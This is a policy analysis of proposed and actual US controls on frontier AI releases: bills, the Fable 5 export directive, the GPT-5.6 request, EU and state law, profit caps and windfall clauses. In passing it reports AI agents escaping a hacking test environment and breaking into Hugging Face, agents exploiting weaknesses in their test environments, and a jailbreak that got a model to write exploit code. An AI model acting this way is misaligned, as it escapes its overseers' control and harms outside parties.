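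A company that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to register, follow a published safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would need a licensed verifier to assess it continuously.

The verifier would judge whether, with the company's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one. The verifier would also have to estimate the model's benefits to society, which is hard to do by testing the model.

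An unfavourable assessment would not by itself block a release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of property damage, and that involves certain weapons, serious unsupervised misconduct by the model, or an escape from human control.

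A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying it could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so the Act would narrow the executive branch's current informal power over releases.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, companies would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal. It notes that three of the four kinds of incident would count even if they caused no harm. The new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license the verifiers, could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary lists no power to lower them. Omitting that power is a mistake if smaller training runs keep producing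 more capable models.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed the Secure AI Act (S.5061) in July 2026. A developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) the parameters and software needed to run a model at least 21 days before release. After testing the model, the NSA would offer guidance that the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill leaves open what happens if the agency has not finished in 21 days or if the agency and the developer disagree about the results. A developer that withheld access would face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

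The bill applies to models that show dangerous capabilities or could be modified to show them. This would cover a small model that a compute threshold would miss. But developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them, especially because a federal board would periodically change the tests.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, went furthest towards licensing the company itself. Her policy framework, which her office announced in October 2026 in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, would require every AI company to have a federal charter, as banks do. Government staff would oversee each stage of safety review and approve releases, and the worst offenders could lose their charters, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

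Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the plan would also separate AI companies from the large technology platforms and give unions and public-interest representatives seats on their boards. A two-person company selling a homework program would need the same kind of permission as the developer of a frontier model. This requirement is far too broad if the aim is only to prevent catastrophes, but Jayapal also wants to curb surveillance and the market power of large companies.

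### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

The companies have moved away from the licence Altman proposed in 2023. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, cites Washington Examiner reporting that OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act. According to King & Spalding, leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

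Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, based on a framework it had published in June 2026. The framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators would review these developers regularly and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

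The draft gives the government less power than the FRONTIER Act does. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that no incident in the leading laboratories' recent reports had caused harm on that scale. The department could go to court before any harm occurred, but it would have to convince the judge of the danger without a precedent to cite.

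### The bills after the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

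According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which blocks a bill by keeping debate open. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democrats are divided over licensing, charters and liability. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government review of the most advanced models and says private audits alone are not enough. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would require approval before release, was still in committee in early November.

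These numbers favour the FRONTIER Act over a charter or a general approval system because it already has support from both parties. Its sponsors still have to settle how it would affect state law. As introduced, the Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Under a summary that Trahan issued in November, more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

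### Incumbents and assessors

The most common economic objection is that a licence protects the companies that can afford it. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, compares the danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors stops construction as effectively as a ban. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and that regulators who know less than the industry are easier to capture. They recommend subsidies for small developers, independent experts, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they regulated. Two of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, so the early case for licensing came partly from companies that could easily have afforded a licence.

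Size limits are the main reply to this objection. The newsletter concedes that under the FRONTIER Act a start-up would not face a licensing board on its first day. But the limits create gaps. A company that spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing would stay below the Act's middle tier, which requires revenue as well as spending. Anthropic's framework would cover the same company if its research spending passed $1 billion in a year.

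Few companies would need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so the shortage of assessors is less serious than the comparison with bridges suggests. Having so few possible clients would also make it harder for verifiers to stay independent, because a verifier that offended one of them could lose much of its income. The Act would require GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent, but GAO could only recommend changes.

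Gottheimer's government reviewers would not depend on developers for income, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts and compete with what developers pay. Norway's few licensing officials failed to notice that Kongsberg's application was false. An AI agency that could refuse licences but had too few people to examine the evidence would either miss false applications too or delay every application.

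### What tests can establish

Even competent assessors may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. Abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and a model that shows no dangerous behaviour in a test may still be capable of it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

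A long list of requirements also makes a safe model more likely to fail at least one of them. Suppose Heron has to pass 100 independent tests, and each wrongly fails a safe model 1 percent of the time. If Heron is safe, its chance of passing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The regulator can allow repeat tests or lower the pass marks, but then unsafe models will pass more often too. Aircraft regulators face the same trade-off, but they have far better measurements.

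*Certified Safe* acknowledges that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, and recommends starting with broader principles while regulators gain experience. Broad principles leave more to officials' judgement, which makes decisions less predictable for developers and gives lobbyists more opportunity to influence them.

This objection is much stronger against a certificate of safety than against licensing in general. Inspectors can check whether a data centre is secure, whether a developer's forecasts were accurate and whether it reported incidents, even if nobody can prove that the model is harmless. Security conditions should also cover model testing, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a hacking test.

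### Open-weight models and foreign developers

An emergency order would come too late for an open-weight model, because nobody can take back its weights once they are published. The Secure AI Act would give officials access to a model before release. That is early enough, but it helps only if officials can act on what they find, and the bill gives them no power to delay publication.

Restricting access is not reliable either. When Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. A month later, Stanford researchers used the model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues note that such imitations did not match the original's abilities, so the $600 figure understates the cost of copying a frontier model. The leak is better evidence that restricted access is unreliable, because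 it spread the model itself rather than an imitation.

American law can require foreign companies to meet its conditions before they sell in the United States, but it can't stop a company abroad from training a model and publishing it there. Opponents conclude that licensing would slow American developers while their foreign rivals carried on. *Certified Safe* counts the loss of American leadership as a reason to keep the burden low. It responds that security checks before training make American models harder for foreign governments to steal. That is a good argument for making security a condition of a licence to train, but a weak one for a long approval process before release.

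### Prior approval and free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official approval before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to censors. The Court held that censors must act quickly, go to court if they want to prevent a showing, and bear the burden of proof there.

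Software raised the same issue in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before they did.

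The case for treating a model's parameters as speech is weaker than the case for source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, while nobody reads a model's billions of numbers as a statement. A release licence for an open-weight model would still regulate publishing, and its opponents would certainly challenge it in court. A training licence is easier to defend because it regulates the security and operation of an industrial process, regardless of what the developer later publishes.

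The FRONTIER Act's short orders and its burden of proof on the government resemble the protections in *Freedman*, and Anthropic's draft comes closer by requiring a judge. Approval regulation is more open to legal challenge because the developer must wait for officials to be satisfied. National security may justify stronger restrictions. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

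### Rules without a licence

Many critics of licensing would instead regulate harmful uses, require developers to disclose what they know and let victims sue. Officials would not have to predict what a model will do. This approach also covers hospitals, banks and police forces that use a model badly, which a developer's licence does not. Alongside their own proposal, Anderljung and colleagues support some measures of this kind, such as having companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. Screening works against any would-be attacker, regardless of which model they used or where its developer is based.

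Members of both parties support liability for AI developers. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it, according to National Law Review. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a similar right to sue over AI agents. Trahan and Hawley have also sponsored bills for verification or testing before release, so both support oversight as well as a right to sue.

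The attack on Hugging Face suits the liability approach in some respects, because the victim was identifiable and a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. But a lawsuit can only come after the damage. A training licence could have let inspectors examine the test environment beforehand, though they would have had to spot a weakness that OpenAI's engineers had missed.

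## How governments control AI releases today

Congress has passed none of these bills, but the federal government has already forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third. Both happened in June 2026, the same month President Trump signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed any licensing system.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

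The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests that measure how well an AI model can attack computer systems. They also had to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government to decide whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

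A ruling that a model is covered has no legal consequences under the order, so the developer does not have to wait, fix anything or pass a test. Section 3(c) states that the framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer cannot rely on it to challenge the NSA's ruling.

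On paper this is weaker than the 1935 registration system, because arms makers had to register and AI developers don't have to ask for a ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

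Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that such a system was never likely to stay voluntary. A developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking, because the benchmark is secret. Taking part also brings a commercial advantage, because the government helps choose who gets early access. Reddy considers whether developers might ignore the framework, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

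### The order to Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer and was for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic says the US government took part in testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

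Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter the company received from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. that day, Friday 12 June. The letter required an export licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to two of its models, including Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, but according to a law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *License To Model*, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

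The administration cited national security, in particular the fear that hostile users could bypass the safeguards, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and when it made its first statement, it had received the government's evidence only verbally.

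On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let selected partners use Mythos again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

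By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised to let officials test major new models and their safeguards before release, to lend them staff and computing power, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. A licensing agency might demand much the same from an applicant, but it would normally have to publish its conditions first.

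### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, before the government had relaxed any of its controls on Anthropic, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An unnamed source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in a staff memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

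OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it began a preview that day for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). That wording suggests less official control than Altman's memo does. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems. In the company's own tests, the most capable version had found flaws in two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

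Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Letter from the Commerce Department | Request from the White House |
| Legal power cited | Export control law | None in the public accounts |
| Reason given | Hostile users might bypass safeguards | Advanced capabilities |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
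| Length of restriction | 14 days for the first Mythos users, 18 for Fable | 12 days |
| Terms of release | New classifier and promises of early access | Preview for partners known to the government |

The White House has denied that it approves releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, includes that denial but also cites two unnamed people who said officials had begun deciding who gets new models. Altman's memo and the clearance of 8 July fit their account better than the denial.

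The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center, a progressive think tank that consistently criticises Trump, cannot know OpenAI's motives, but OpenAI did say that it regarded the limited preview as the surest way to a broad release. When Joseph Green pressed arms exporters to give up a sale in the 1930s, they could insist on a licence, as Robert Cuse did. OpenAI had no assurance that it could insist in the same way. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its head, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If that request came before the directive, other developers had even more reason to treat a request as an order.

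### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft in late July and suggested changes, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about what they called its "unpredictable approach". They asked how officials judge whether a model threatens national security, which law supports the export control orders, which agencies decide, and what a company can do if it disagrees. They also warned that foreign customers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could shut off American ones without notice. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that Chinese models attract companies mainly because they are cheap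 and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the unpredictability made the problem worse.

Keeping the framework secret also gives an advantage to the companies that have read it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, most open-source developers had not read it, and a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish it. The White House had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two are not independent.

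Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page public document, on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises four layers of checks: it will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor, and give its board a role in oversight. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from accessing systems without authorization. These promises do not give officials the power to block a release.

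The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their representatives met administration officials on 3 December to agree on dates, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to hiring auditors by 31 December and having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. No law requires the companies to keep these public promises.

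In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The same month three federal agencies, including the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their test environments, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They also recommend assessing the risks before each training run and starting the run only when the company's leadership is satisfied.

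### What existing statutes allow

An executive order cannot by itself require developers to obtain a licence. Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have required preclearance only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. Three existing statutes might support some control over AI releases.

The administration has used only export control law. Its letter to Anthropic cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a particular company to get a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia. The directive, however, applied to foreigners of every nationality. *Commerce Department Extends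 Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

A harder problem for the government is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer abroad types a question into Fable, the model stays on Anthropic's computers and only the answer goes abroad. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may lack that power now.

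As under ITAR, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a model's answer as a release, because the user never sees the parameters. The government could reply that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train a copy of the model on them, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that the rules do not restrict giving compiled software to foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

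Export law is a much firmer basis for control when a developer sends a model's parameters abroad or lets a foreign employee work with them directly, because either probably counts as releasing the technology. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public, so they are of little use once a developer has published an open-weight model. They also apply only to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, and a developer that checked nationality could have kept serving them.

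According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is an even weaker basis than export control for restricting remote access to AI models. The Act lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a national emergency, and existing sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it requires a threat that comes largely from abroad.

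The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly helps the government obtain goods and services. The president can require a company to fill defence orders before others, which could give the armed forces priority access to a model or computing power. The Act is a poor basis for keeping a model from the public, because it allows control of general civilian distribution only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence. A model is unlikely to count as scarce, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost. The Act's powers to gather information are more useful. President Joe Biden used them in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs and safety test results, a requirement that resembled registration. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

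### Europe and the American states

The European Union can legally stop a release, though it does not require developers to get approval first. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

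Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These powers apply mainly after a model reaches the market, which is too late for open-weight models.

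California's law has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation but can't block a model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

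Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Without such a standard, Illinois has no more basis than California or New York for refusing a release.

### Discretion or a statute

Discretionary control let the Commerce Department act three days after Fable's release, sooner than most agencies could process an application. But the model had already reached the public, and the government had helped to test its safeguards beforehand without deciding whether the release should go ahead. A licensing requirement would have forced the government to decide before the launch. A statute can also provide for emergencies, as the FRONTIER Act's temporary orders would.

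The strongest argument for a statute is predictability. Anthropic had cooperated with officials before the launch and still received an order to stop, under an unpublished standard. It argued that a rule against releasing any model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every such jailbreak. That argument serves the company's interests, but developers do need to know how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. A statute would help only if it or the regulator set that threshold.

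Appeal was possible in theory, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary law on reviewing agency action, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the first ground on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide. Anthropic negotiated instead. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the sale. A developer in that position is unlikely to sue even if it has a strong case, so a statutory right of appeal would need short deadlines to be useful.

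The Center for American Progress worries most about political favour. Its hypothetical example is the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and refusing it to the Democrats. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises a more concrete suspicion. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether the directive was motivated by concern about safety or a wish to hurt the company.

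The available evidence does not establish whether the government played favourites. It had a specific technical report about Fable, and it restricted OpenAI two weeks later although Altman had no comparable quarrel with it. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legally binding order. A licensing agency could also play favourites, but if it had to publish its standard and its reasons, a rejected developer could show a court that a rival had won approval on weaker evidence.

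## Ways to limit the profits of AI companies

Even if a government can delay or withdraw a model, the developer's shareholders keep everything they earn from it. Congress tried capping arms makers' profits on government contracts, but a similar cap on AI developers would cover only their government work. Most proposals for AI companies therefore target something broader, such as investors' returns, the company's total profit or its shares.

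### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, more than it thought it could raise as a charity, so it announced a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit that the company negotiated with each of them, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The first investors had a limit of 100 times their stake, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones.

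If someone invests *I*, the limit is *m* times the investment, and the stake would otherwise return *V*, the nonprofit receives:

max(0, *V* − *mI*)

TechCrunch worked out that an investor who put in $10 million would not notice the cap until the stake had returned $1 billion.

| Return without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
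| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Very few investments ever return 100 times their cost, so the cap hardly reduced the reward for backing OpenAI. It mattered only if the company became one of the most valuable in history. The cap may also have been set to rise. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that it would increase by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 200 after four years and 1,500 after fifteen.

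In May 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would remove its profit caps. He wrote that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the most advanced AI, but not in a world with many companies developing it. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, argued that investors had little reason to fight the caps, which affected only enormous returns, unless they had begun to expect such returns. OpenAI might also have had to repay investors $26.6 billion if the caps had stayed. The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that OpenAI needed the change, arguing that a limit of 100 times the original investment did not really restrict its ability to raise funds.

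The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to challenge the plan in court, on conditions that included the nonprofit's right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, and every shareholder now owns ordinary stock with no limit on its returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

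Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose all the investors and employees had caps totaling $2 trillion and would have received everything below that amount. The figure is invented, and the table leaves out the warrant and any shares the company issues later.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
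| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new structure pays the nonprofit more than the profit caps would have if OpenAI is merely very successful, and much less if it succeeds on the scale the caps were designed for. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stressed the first advantage in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the nonprofit received far too little and argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.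 The warrant makes up part of the difference. A source quoted by The Information said it could bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion.

By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it had given about $41 million in grants during the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It had owned the new shares for only two months, and it has committed $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks. Still, a charity has to sell shares before it can give away their value as cash, and so does a government fund that owns AI stock.

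### The windfall clause

A windfall clause limits the company's profit instead of each investor's return. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They measured the profit to be given away against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. With world output of $120 trillion, the brackets in their illustration would be:

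| Part of annual profit | As a share of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | above 10% | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $160 billion on the remaining $800 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5 percent of its profit. With a profit of $200 billion, it would owe $0.8 billion.

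Promising to give windfall profits to charity costs a company little when it makes the promise, and American courts give directors wide freedom to make such commitments. But if the windfall arrives, the company will have a very strong incentive to escape the promise and plenty of money to fight it in court.

A company with $2 trillion of profit could cut its payment from $170.8 billion to $17.6 billion by splitting into two companies with $1 trillion of profit each, which would owe $8.8 billion apiece. Its owners could also transfer the model to a new company that had never signed the clause, or pay themselves through charges that reduce the reported profit. The clause can guard against this by counting the profits of all related companies together and making any buyer of the model take on the obligation. Somebody also needs the right to sue to enforce the clause. American law does not generally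 enforce a bare promise of a gift, so the commitment has to be a contract in which the other side gives something in return.

A government could avoid some of these problems by imposing the ceiling itself. A law would bind companies that never volunteered, including a newcomer that overtook the signatories. Elected politicians would decide how to spend the money. OpenAI's cap bound only OpenAI, and lasted only as long as the company, its investors and two state officials wanted it. But a national law would send profits earned from customers worldwide to one country's treasury, while companies can use a windfall clause to benefit people everywhere.

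A legal cap on investors' returns would also be hard to apply once shares trade on an exchange. Suppose an early investor pays $1 million for shares whose returns are capped at 100 times that amount, then sells them to a pension fund for $90 million. If the cap stays with the shares, the pension fund can never receive more than $100 million, a gain of about 11 percent. If the cap starts again with each buyer, the early investor can escape it by selling. A cap on the company's profit avoids this problem, but once profit reaches the cap, the owners gain nothing from cutting costs further. Wartime taxes of 90 and 100 percent had a similar weakness.

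### Taxes on profit and revenue

An excess profits tax starts much lower, just above a normal return, so lawmakers have to decide what return is normal for a frontier developer. Average past earnings, one of the two measures in the American tax of 1940, would be a poor measure for AI because many developers made losses in their early years.

The other measure, 8 percent of invested capital, would favour developers that own their computers over those that rent them. Suppose two developers each earn $15 billion and face an 80 percent tax on profit above 8 percent of capital.

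| Billions of dollars | Rents its computers | Owns its data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 20 | 100 |
| Normal profit | 1.6 | 8 |
| Excess profit | 13.4 | 7 |
| Tax | 10.7 | 5.6 |

The law could count rented computers as the developer's capital, but it would then have to stop their owner from counting them too. A developer's most valuable asset may also barely appear in its accounts, because companies usually record research as an expense in the year they pay for it.

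Another difficulty is how to treat past losses. In October 2025 Obsolete cited a projection that OpenAI would use up $115 billion in cash by 2029. If a company could deduct all its earlier losses, the government might collect nothing for years after the company became profitable. If it could deduct none, the government would take most of the gain from a successful project and bear none of the cost of a failed one. A compromise is to let companies carry losses forward with interest, so that they pay the tax only after they have recovered what they spent plus a normal return.

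A tax on revenue avoids these calculations. France introduced a 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2019, and Britain followed with a 2 percent tax in 2020. At 3 percent, a developer with $40 billion of AI revenue would pay $1.2 billion. That is 6 percent of a $20 billion profit but 60 percent of a $2 billion profit, and the developer would owe the same amount if it made a loss. A revenue tax is therefore a poor way to limit profit, although it raises money sooner than a profit tax would.

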